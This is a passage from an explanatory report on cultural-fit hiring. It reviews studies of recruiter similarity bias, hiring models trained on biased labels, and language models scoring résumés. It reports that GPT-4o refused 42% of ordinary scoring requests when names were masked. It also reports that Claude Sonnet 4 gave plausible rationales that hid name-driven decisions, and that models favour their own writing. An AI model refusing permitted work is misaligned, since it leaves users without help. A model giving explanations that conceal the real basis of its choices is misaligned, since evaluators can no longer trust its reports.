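This study doesn't directly confirm the 1994 result, because Cable and Judge did not measure recruiters' own values. They cite a 1990 study by Rynes and Gerhart, which found that interviewers judge fit by their organization's attributes and not just by personal preference. Recruiters may therefore be trying to represent their employer, but with an inaccurate impression of the candidate.

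These impressions predicted job offers. Recruiters rated fit on a five-point scale, and none of the 28 applicants in the bottom two categories received an offer, compared with 12% in the middle category, 48% in the next and 80% in the top one. Fit alone may not explain the whole difference, because recruiters also used the interview to judge everything else about a candidate. But it still strongly predicted offers after Cable and Judge controlled for liking, attractiveness, grades, experience, sex and race.

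### Experiments with class and ethnic cues

In field studies like these, similar candidates may also be better in ways nobody measured. Experiments can rule this out by giving employers equally qualified applicants who differ only in a cue such as a hobby or style of self-presentation.

In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) studied hiring at large American law firms. Signs of a privileged background helped male applicants but not female ones. In a survey experiment and interviews, lawyers saw higher-class candidates of both sexes as better fits with the firms' culture and clients. But they also suspected higher-class women of being less committed to a full-time career, which canceled the advantage. A candidate can therefore be judged a better fit and still be no more likely to get an interview.

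Thomas (2018), in *The Labor Market Value of Taste*, tested whether class cues matter in more ordinary jobs. She sent 2,096 résumés to 1,048 openings in customer service, sales, administration and clerical work in four US cities. Each employer received two near-identical résumés from applicants of the same sex. One applicant belonged to a classical music club and a tennis league, and the other to a country music club and a bowling league.

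Taste made a difference only for women who applied for jobs dealing with customers. Across the 324 openings in this group, the tennis players got 53 positive responses (16.4%) and the bowlers got 43 (13.3%). The gap in all positive responses was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the gap in formal interview requests was. Thomas had predicted that this group would show the largest effect, which makes a chance result less likely. She describes the effect as small, well below the effects that other experiments have found for race and below the one for men at elite law firms.

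Thomas also asked 1,428 hiring managers to rate pairs of these résumés on five-point scales. On average, they rated the applicants with highbrow tastes 0.15 points higher on polish and 0.05 higher on competence, but 0.06 lower on warmth. The more a manager liked lowbrow pastimes, the less warm they rated the highbrow applicant relative to the other one. Liking highbrow pastimes made no clear difference to the warmth ratings. Her estimates imply that a manager who disliked bowling, bluegrass and barbecuing would rate the highbrow applicant about 0.10 points warmer than the other one, while a manager who liked all three would rate the highbrow applicant about 0.14 points colder.

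This is direct evidence of similarity bias, but the effect is slight and did not drive the managers' preferences about whom to interview. They preferred the highbrow applicants mainly because those applicants seemed more polished, even though many of the managers liked bowling themselves. Some apparent similarity bias may be a preference for people of higher status.

A Norwegian experiment that used video instead of résumés found much larger effects. Bye, Horverak and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural fit and ethnic background in the job interview*, showed 78 managers clips of job applicants and varied one applicant's ethnicity and style of self-presentation. In the style that clashed with Norwegian norms, the applicant presented an idealized self-image. In the other, the applicant stressed enthusiasm and willingness to work (Bye, Sandal and colleagues, 2011, in *Med døren på gløtt*, the project's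 Norwegian report).

Managers were about six times less likely to hire the applicant with the clashing style. That figure comes from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities. If the figure is a ratio of odds, and managers chose the conforming applicant half the time, they would choose the other about 14% of the time. They saw the applicant with the clashing style as less similar to themselves, less likable, a worse fit for the organization and less likely to perform well, but they rated both versions of the applicant about equally on fit with the job.

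The applicant's ethnicity had no direct effect on these judgments. But in an earlier survey by members of the same research group, immigrants from four regions considered an idealized self-presentation more important in a job interview than Norwegians did. Managers who apply the same standard to everyone will therefore tend to reject more immigrants. One could defend the managers because someone who claims to excel at everything is hard to believe, but some of the immigrants interviewed for the project thought applicants were supposed to give an idealized picture.

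Interviewers may also apply different standards to different applicants. Wolgast (2017) found that recruiters focused more on whether applicants of Arabic origin had adopted the majority's norms and would match the team. With applicants from their own ethnic group, recruiters asked more about whether the applicant's abilities met the demands of the job. An applicant who spends the interview answering questions about norms has less time to show they can do the work.

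### Do managers improve on a test?

Employers might accept some bias if experienced interviewers also noticed things that tests miss. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined this at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which labeled each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the result but could hire whom they liked. The data from after the test was introduced covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

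An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* estimated that new employees stayed about 15% longer once a workplace had adopted the test. Longer stays mattered to these firms because they gave employees weeks of paid training, and half left within about 99 days.

Hoffman and his coauthors then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those hires should have been better. The researchers also had data on output per hour for some of the firms, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity. They concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

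The study's data did not include job offers, which is an important gap. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have overruled the test. The researchers ran several analyses to limit this problem, but managers' exceptions were still their own choices rather than part of an experiment.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to cultural fit. The researchers did not know why managers made each exception, and the employees worked individually, so getting on with teammates mattered less than it would in a consultancy. But the case for hiring on fit is strongest when the outcome is retention, and in this study retention was worse where managers used more discretion.

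Interviewers still widely believe that they can judge personality accurately, though decades of research suggest that they aren't good at it. Cable and Judge cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's name for this, the "interview illusion." But interviewers aren't hopeless at it, since in other research that Cable and Judge cite, strangers' ratings of someone's personality agreed with that person's own description more than chance would predict.

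Unstructured interviews leave interviewers free to act on such confidence. Many of Rivera's interviewers opened with small talk about hobbies or hometowns and looked for something in common. Structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same job-related questions, have higher validity, but Cable and Judge point out that these interviews typically work by removing subjective impressions of fit. They suggest that employers who want to assess fit could instead structure interviews around the organization's culture.

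### When similarity might be useful information

Similarity could still help people work together. *The value of value congruence* (Edwards and Cable, 2009) tested a model in which employees who share their organization's values are more satisfied and more inclined to stay because they communicate better, find others more predictable, like them more and trust them more. At Rivera's firms, interviewers might later work long hours with the people they chose, so the airplane test had some practical relevance. Rivera accepts that similarity can improve trust and communication in a team, but also cites research suggesting that it can make members less attentive to their tasks and worse at making decisions.

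An interviewer with a similar background may also understand a candidate's record better. One banker who had gone to Yale knew that a candidate's major there was among the toughest, though others might have thought it easy. Knowing this helps an interviewer judge ability, but it helps only candidates who happen to meet an interviewer from their own university. The firm could get the same benefit by telling all its interviewers which majors are hard.

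Interviewers use these arguments to justify more than they support. Edwards and Cable's model concerns values shared with an organization, not a love of squash shared with one interviewer. Similarity to an interviewer can indicate how well someone will work with a team only if the interviewer belongs to the team or resembles it. Rivera's interviewers often assumed this and used themselves as a stand-in for the whole firm.

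The studies described here can't settle the matter, because those that measured similarity did not follow candidates into the job, while Hoffman and his coauthors followed people into the job but did not measure similarity. A decisive study would need both. It would test whether similarity to the interviewer predicts later performance among people whose job-related answers were equally good. In its simplest form, the calculation is

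performance = *a* + *b* × answers + *c* × similarity + error.

If *c* is close to zero, similarity adds nothing to what the answers already show, and any extra credit for it is bias. If *c* is positive, similarity helps predict performance, but interviewers may still give it too much weight. To find out, researchers would repeat the calculation with the interviewer's rating in place of performance. If sharing a hobby raised a candidate's rating as much as ten extra points on the answers would, but predicted only as much extra performance as one point, interviewers would be overvaluing the hobby tenfold.

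For the data to be useful, someone who knows nothing about the candidate's or the interviewer's background should score the answers. Someone other than the interviewer should judge performance, because a manager who prefers people like himself may also overrate their work. The employer should also assign interviewers at random and hire some people on their answers alone. Otherwise, if interviewers hold candidates who resemble them to a lower standard, those they hire may be weaker in ways the answers don't capture, which could hide a real benefit of similarity.

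Researchers should also measure similarity to the team separately from similarity to the interviewer. Suppose the recruiter who interviews Carla warms to her because they both look after a parent, but will never work with her. If similarity helps by making communication within a team easier, what they have in common should not predict how she will perform unless her future colleagues share it.

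## What does a model learn from past hiring decisions and fit ratings?

A model trained on past hiring decisions or fit ratings learns to predict those decisions or ratings. It learns to identify who will do the job well only to the extent that the recruiters could. Developers give the software records of many past candidates. Each record contains inputs, such as a résumé or an interview transcript, and a label, which is the recorded judgment or outcome to reproduce. The software adjusts its weights until its predictions come close to the labels, which are its only standard for what makes a good candidate.

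*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) reports that developers of interview-scoring software often use people's opinions as labels. It cites an experiment with mock job interviews in which an automated assessment often rated men well above women on qualities such as enthusiasm and competence. The experimenters suspected that the labelers had relied on gender stereotypes. In another simulated hiring study, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, trained annotators rated the "hireability" of 733 people from recorded interviews, and the researchers trained models on those ratings. Hireability is a single overall impression, much like a fit rating. If raters favor people similar to themselves, as human interviewers tend to, the labels will mix that preference with whatever the raters noticed about ability, a problem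 called label contamination.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a recruiter's fit rating is

*R* = 0.3*Q* + 0.6*S* + noise,

where *Q* is the candidate's job-related quality and *S* is the candidate's similarity to the recruiter. The noise is everything that varies by accident, such as the recruiter's mood. The three parts are unrelated to each other, and *Q*, *S* and *R* each have a variance of 1. Later job performance has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and none with similarity. The rating's validity is therefore 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which happens to match the corrected average for fit and performance in the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues.

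Suppose a developer trains a model on so many of these ratings that it predicts everything in them except the noise. Its score is 0.3*Q* + 0.6*S*, which has a variance of 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The score's correlation is therefore 0.15/0.67 = 0.22 with performance and 0.6/0.67 = 0.89 with similarity.

Suppose two groups of applicants have the same average quality, but their average similarity to the recruiter differs by half a standard deviation. The recruiter's ratings of the two groups then differ by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the model's scores differ by 0.3/0.67, or 0.45. If the spread within each group is treated as 1 and the cutoff is one standard deviation above the lower-rated group's average, 15.9% of that group pass under both the recruiter and the model. In the other group, 24.2% pass under the recruiter and 29.0% under the model.

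| | Recruiter's rating | Model trained on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with similarity | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Validity for performance | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Impact ratio | 0.66 | 0.55 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as more accurate than the recruiter, but it is also more biased. Both differences arise because the model removes the noise from his decisions. Depending on his mood, the recruiter sometimes accepted a candidate with whom he had nothing in common, and he might have accepted someone he rejected if he had seen them on another day. The model gives that person the same low score every time. A score based on quality alone would have had a validity of 0.5 and an impact ratio of 1, but training on the ratings does not reward the model for separating quality from similarity.

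Pooling the ratings of many recruiters removes their individual tastes but not the tastes they share. Suppose half the variation in *S* is personal to each recruiter, like a taste for squash, and half is common to all of them because they attended similar universities. A model without data on which recruiter a candidate met can't predict the personal half, so that half averages out as noise. Validity rises to 0.29, but if the two groups differ only in the common half, the impact ratio falls further, to 0.47. Using recruiters from different backgrounds would reduce the common half.

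### Why deleting race or sex does not delete similarity

In the example, removing race and sex from the inputs would still leave nearly all the variation in similarity for the model to learn. If the groups are the same size, group membership accounts for only about 6% of that variation, and the other 94% is between people in the same group.

Similarity is hard to delete because nobody records it as a single item. Suppose the model has no direct measure of similarity (*S*), but hobbies, schools and choice of words together correlate with it at 0.8. The model would put weight on those instead, and its score would still correlate with similarity at 0.68, higher than the recruiter's own 0.60.

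Real application materials contain many such clues. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy to test how bias passes from labels to a model. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then deliberately biased them by adding *b* points on average for men and subtracting *b* for women. They turned the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarize a text, and trained models to predict the biased scores. The models did not receive the applicants' gender as an input.

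It made little difference. From the embeddings alone, another model could tell which of a randomly chosen man and woman was which 99.6% of the time. To measure the bias, the researchers rewrote applications with male or female names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. Their mathematics gives the average advantage of the male version as

baseline gap + 2*b* × 0.91.

The 0.91 is how much the rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. If applications contained no trace of gender, this number would be zero and none of the added bias would pass through. The baseline gap was −0.64 points, a slight advantage for women, so adding one point for men and subtracting one for women produced an advantage for men of about 1.2 points. When *b* reached 2.5, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero, and the average true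 score of that top fifth fell too.

Isley and colleagues next removed the gendered names, pronouns and other cues before computing the embeddings. A model could still tell the man from the woman 81.3% of the time. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) reports similar results for résumés stripped of names, gendered words and hobbies, with 75% for a simple word-counting model and 82% for a more advanced one. An interview transcript probably contains more clues to gender than a résumé, because people choose their own words and examples. Adding sound and video may increase bias further. In the study of 733 interviews, adding voice and visual features to the words increased bias and improved accuracy only marginally.

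Isley and colleagues got much better results when they replaced the embeddings with 396 specific measures that admissions staff considered relevant. Models trained on these measures showed almost no gender bias, but that depended on the measures leaving out gender. When the researchers biased the labels in favor of economics, business and engineering majors, the quality of the selected class fell as the bias grew, because an applicant's major was among the measures. Similarity bias can cause the same problem. If a recruiter favors people with careers like his own, his decisions will distort the weight a model gives to work experience, and no employer would remove work experience from the measures.

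Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known case of a model that picked up such clues. Amazon began building it in 2014 and trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), which relays a Reuters report. The tool penalized the word "women's". Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral, but gave it up by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool would not find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Most people blame biased hiring records, but Isley and colleagues point out that this could also happen with perfectly fair labels. If the data left out job-relevant facts that correlate with gender, a model could use gendered words as a stand-in for them.

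Employers can also keep the model's scores unchanged and require a balanced shortlist. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) found that requiring equal selection at the screening stage fails to make the workforce more diverse when the algorithm's scores correlate strongly with the hiring manager's. Scores from a model trained on the manager's own ratings are likely to correlate this strongly, so the manager will tend to give lower ratings to the lower-scoring candidates added for balance.

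### Outcomes are missing for everyone the firm rejected

Training a model on job performance instead of opinions is difficult mainly because a firm only learns how someone performs after hiring them. At the large American company studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), recruiters rejected about 95% of 88,666 applications on the résumé alone, and the company hired roughly 0.6% of applicants. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

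How developers handle the missing outcomes of rejected applicants can reverse the direction of the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, analyzed three options mathematically. A developer can train the model to predict the human decision, which exists for every applicant, or count everyone who was rejected as a failure. In both cases, the more biased the manager was against a group, the lower the model scores that group. The third option is to train the model only on people who were hired, to predict how well they did. With this option, greater bias by the manager makes the model more favorable to the group.

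A model trained on biased hiring decisions can favor the group that was held to a higher standard. Suppose a manager hires most applicants who seem decent but accepts people from one group only if they are outstanding in the interview. The data contain each hire's résumé and later performance but not the interview. In these data, people from this group with ordinary résumés perform excellently, so the model will predict the same for the next applicant from the group with a similar résumé.

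The result holds only if managers know something useful that the data omit and performance is measured without bias. Both conditions are doubtful for fit. Li and colleagues found that applicants chosen by stricter résumé screeners did no better in later interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners knew little of use beyond the data. Supervisors' ratings of performance may also share the recruiter's bias. A model that favors a group is still not accurate, and Rambachan and Roth note that its overestimate for the group grows with the manager's bias. In the theoretical model of *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a firm does better with an algorithm that reverses past prejudice when that prejudice was mild, and with one that inherits the prejudice when it was severe.

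### Copying the current staff

Some developers look for people who resemble a company's current employees rather than use ratings of applicants. The vendor pymetrics did this with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use.

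A method like this can recover the recruiters' preferences without using any ratings. If the firm in the invented example hired everyone whose fit rating was at least one standard deviation above average, or about 16% of applicants, its staff would be 0.46 standard deviations above the average applicant in quality and 0.92 above in similarity. A model based on what distinguishes staff from applicants would therefore give similarity twice the weight of quality, as the recruiters did.

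Using only the best employees helps, but not enough. Performance in the example doesn't depend on similarity to the recruiter, so picking the better-performing half of the staff raises average quality to about 0.8 while similarity stays close to 0.9. Because everyone the firm hired had to get past the recruiter, these top performers still differ from applicants at least as much in resembling the recruiter as in being good at the job.

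If the firm uses the model trained on all its staff to hire the top-scoring 16% of applicants in the next round, the average similarity of new employees rises from 0.92 to 1.36. The share of hires who are less similar than the average applicant falls from about 14% under the recruiters to about 0.5% under the model. A developer who retrains the model on these employees will have almost no examples of dissimilar people who did well, and so almost no evidence that similarity doesn't matter.

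The evidence from pymetrics is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues examined about 4 million applications from 2018 to 2022. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. These gaps appeared even though the games contain no names or hobbies and pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from each model. But the study did not test whether using current staff as the example to copy caused them.

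### Noise and exploration

Inconsistent recruiters may be useful to a developer if the noise in their decisions is what lets unfamiliar people into the data. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues formally that a model can remove past bias if human decisions were noisy enough, and otherwise preserves or worsens it. He tested this at a large company that was hiring software engineers and had trained a model to predict who would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the model overrode the human screeners for randomly chosen applicants. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer, and were more productive once hired. The gains came from unconventional candidates, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without referrals, whom screeners had judged inconsistently in the past. Some of the model's advantage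 was in soft skills, including cultural fit.

This is good evidence that a model trained on past data need not repeat past preferences. The model worked because it predicted success at a later stage instead of the screeners' choices, and because the screeners had been erratic enough to let some unusual people through. An employer can't count on its screeners being that erratic, and a model that replaces them removes the source of variation.

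*Hiring as Exploration* proposes to put the variation back on purpose. Li and colleagues treat hiring as what computer scientists call a contextual bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Playing the machine with the best record pays well now, while trying another may reveal a better one. A standard hiring model only does the former. Theirs scores each applicant as

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

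Uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics are rare in the data. In another invented example, two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%. The uncertainty is 2 percentage points for the applicant with a common background and 8 for the one with a rare background, so they score about 14 and 26, and the second gets the interview. As results come in for people like her, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink. If those people do badly, the predicted chance also falls.

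The researchers trained a standard model and an exploring one on applications from 2016 and 2017 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They then had each model select as many applicants to interview as the recruiters had, from 39,947 applications received between January 2018 and April 2019.

| | Human recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
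| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models far outperformed the recruiters, but the standard model cut the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants by more than half. The exploring model raised that share to well above these groups' 13% share of all applicants, though its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the standard model's. When the exploring model had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, 14% of the applicants it selected were still Black or Hispanic. The Asian share, however, rose from 43% to 63%, because once the model could not use the one trait these applicants commonly shared, their education and work histories made them look more unusual.

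These were not live trials, and many of the applicants the models chose had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated their hiring rates from interviewed applicants with similar records. That is reasonable if recruiters knew nothing important beyond the records, and the comparison of strict and lenient screeners supports it. The models did not visibly learn anything over the 16 months. The evidence that the exploring model learns faster comes from a simulation in which one group's applicants steadily improved until all of them would have been hired. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring model detected the change much sooner, because the standard model rarely chose any of them to learn from.

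Exploration can supply missing outcomes, but it doesn't remove bias from the outcomes it records. The outcome here was whether the company hired the person, and its interviewers graded candidates on cultural fit as well as technical and communication skills. A model that explores will therefore get better at finding people who match those interviewers' preferences, including any preference for candidates like themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiring decisions may be biased, and interpret their results as improvement by the firm's own standards. The few performance ratings they had didn't count against the models. Candidates the recruiters preferred were less likely to earn a top rating, while the models' scores had either a weak positive relation or no clear relation to earning one.

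The company rejected so many people on paper because each interview took skilled employees away from their work. An AI interviewer can interview thousands more at little cost. This gives the company more answers from unfamiliar candidates, but it still has to hire some of them to learn how they would perform in the job.

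## How do language models judge candidates when told about a company's culture?

A language model can score candidates for cultural fit without the employer's hiring records, but if the employer doesn't define fit, the model applies its own standard. When researchers added a company's name and culture description to the prompt, several models began to favor candidates with Black or female names over others with the same résumé. Models can also score the same facts differently depending on the wording. Most of this evidence comes from résumés rather than interviews.

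### What goes into the prompt

A general-purpose language model can score an interview without being trained on recruiters' ratings. It needs only a prompt, the text it receives as input, which usually contains a job description, a rubric and the transcript, and sometimes a statement about the company's culture. The model produces a score as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested models by prompting them with only a masked résumé and a job description.

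Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe a system that includes culture. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares a candidate's materials with a text about the company's values and rates seven categories, including communication, ownership and "growth mindset". The system then ranks candidates by

total = *β* × technical fit + (1 − *β*) × culture fit − risk penalty,

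where the employer chooses *β*, the weight on technical fit. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 on technical fit and 0.5 on culture, another scores 0.7 and 0.8, and neither has a penalty. The second candidate wins by 0.75 to 0.70 if *β* is 0.5, and the first wins by 0.82 to 0.72 if it is 0.8.

In a trial with 64 applicants for a programming job, an experienced recruiter would have advanced 21. The system picked 16 of those and two others. It largely agreed with one recruiter, but Filatova and colleagues did not test the culture score separately. Naming seven categories also doesn't define good "communication", so the model has to use its own definition if the company's text doesn't provide one.

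### A fit score with no definition

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models for a rating from 1 to 10 on "Japanese Workplace Cultural Fit". The prompt was in Japanese and did not explain the term. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of 60 résumés appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's names.

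On average, the versions with women's names scored 0.14 points higher on cultural fit and 0.16 higher on overall evaluation. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so we would expect the opposite if the models had taken fit to mean resemblance to the people who run Japanese companies. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models apply a general preference for diversity. The similar gap in overall evaluation does suggest that the bias had little to do with Japanese workplaces.

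Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no clear difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

With the names removed, the male and female versions were identical, yet their scores still differed about 17% of the time, even though the researchers had set the models to give repeatable answers. This noise was typically 0.57 points, about four times the average gender gap in fit scores, so it could affect a single candidate's score more than gender does. Over many candidates, though, the noise averages out and the gender gap remains.

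### Names, wording and facts

Two candidates' scores can differ for three reasons, which people often confuse. Carla, the product manager from the earlier examples, can illustrate them.

| What differs | Example | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name | "Carla" becomes "Carl" | No change |
| Only the wording | Her short answers become long and polished, with the same facts | No change, unless the job needs that style |
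| The facts | She has written decisions down for ten years, and another candidate never has | A change, if the job needs this habit |

Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment is about names, so it doesn't show how a model would treat Carla's short answers or whether it would credit her experience.

### Adding the company to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that treat candidates fairly in a simple experiment also do so in a more realistic one. They took real résumés of information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

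In the simple version, these warnings seemed to work. The researchers then added a company's name, usually the job's location, and text from its careers page. With text from Meta, most of the models clearly favored Black candidates. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four warnings.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal correction |
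|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 | 8.9 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The models also favored women over men, though usually by less. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Meta's page included passages about diversity, but deleting them left gaps of similar size.

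The models also became more selective when the prompt included Meta's details, which explains part of the change. Mistral's interview rate fell from 87% to 40%. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a small preference to change the decision. If the model's assessments follow a bell curve, the same preference would change about 1.8 times as many decisions at a 40% interview rate as at 87%. Mistral's gap grew almost sixfold, so selectivity alone doesn't explain the increase.

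Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, location and culture text together and didn't test the culture text alone, so it is less clear how much of the effect came from the culture text. An employer can conclude that a model that seems fair with a bare prompt may not be fair once these details are added, but not that culture statements in particular cause bias.

Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced the racial gap to 0.1 points for Gemini and 3.9 for GPT-4o. Telling them to accept only about the top 10% of candidates raised the gap again, to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

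The reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's name or pronouns, and no explanation mentioned race or gender. One résumé described a long career in military IT. The model called these skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but gave the same background as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

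### Correcting the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction that doesn't depend on instructions. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black candidates and for texts about White candidates, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They found one for gender in the same way. During scoring, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For one direction, the calculation is

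**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**,

where **v** is the original activation, **u** is the direction, **v** · **u** is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. Everything at right angles to **u** stays the same.

The average racial gap fell below one percentage point in all four corrected models. The correction also reduced bias when résumés signaled race through a college affiliation instead of a name. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

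The correction can also make a model more lenient toward both groups. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the correction, and about 67% of both afterwards. The experiment didn't measure who deserved an interview, so we can't tell from it whether the decisions improved. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which employers using a closed model such as GPT-4o don't have.

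### Does the direction of bias stay the same?

Newer models differ in which groups they favor, if any. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, using pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Every model from 2024 or later either favored Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

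This is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues gave the models the company's name and the job's location without a culture statement. So their result doesn't show whether a fuller prompt would make a gap reappear in GPT-5.4-mini.

Other studies suggest that models don't always favor the same group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit by An and colleagues in which models including GPT-4o gave Black men lower scores but favored Black women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for the women.

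Like models trained on hiring records, language models can respond to cues that remain after names are removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities associated with different ethnic groups and genders, without changing the qualifications. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian cues tended to rank highest, and those with Malay and Indian cues lowest. When models compared each résumé with a version without these details, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average.

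Some of these activities might be relevant to a job. A robotics club, for example, could suggest technical interest. But in a separate test of four models, Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, and the Chinese version won most often even though no job required a particular language. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the differences.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

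Many candidates use AI to prepare their applications, so a model may score text that it or a similar model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before AI writing tools were common. They had language models write a new summary for each résumé based on the rest of its text, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original.

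The researchers adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and other features of the writing. They measured bias as the chance that a model chose its own version minus the chance that it chose the human one. For GPT-4o the difference was 82 percentage points, so it would choose its own version about 91% of the time. The difference was 79 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3. All three often chose their own summary even when human judges had preferred the original. The preference was usually weaker but still present when the models only polished a person's text.

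Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, with five human-written résumés and five AI versions of them competing for four interviews. Depending on the occupation, candidates whose résumés used text written by the scoring model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

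When choosing between two AI summaries, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Some of this "self-preference" could therefore be a preference for polished AI prose in general, in which case a candidate could benefit from using an AI model even if the employer uses a different one.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the bias to 61 points for GPT-4o, 30 for Llama and 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote of each model and two much smaller ones reduced it further, to between 23 and 30 points. But adding two models that chose at random would also halve the bias, because they would outvote the main model a quarter of the time, whether it was right or wrong. An employer who uses such a panel should check that it still picks the better answer.

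These tests used résumé summaries, so the size of the effect in interviews is unknown. The risk is probably greatest in text interviews, where candidates can paste in an AI-written answer. Candidates who rehearse an AI-written answer for a spoken interview will probably change some of the wording.

### Interviews from the UK and India

For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, who recorded answers to five general interview questions. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical problems reduced the set to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

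GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each transcript from 1 to 5 on several statements about four qualities. The prompt included definitions of the qualities and an instruction not to speculate about the candidate's background, but no company or culture statement. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen UK transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen Indian one, counting a tie as half. Equal scores would give 50%.

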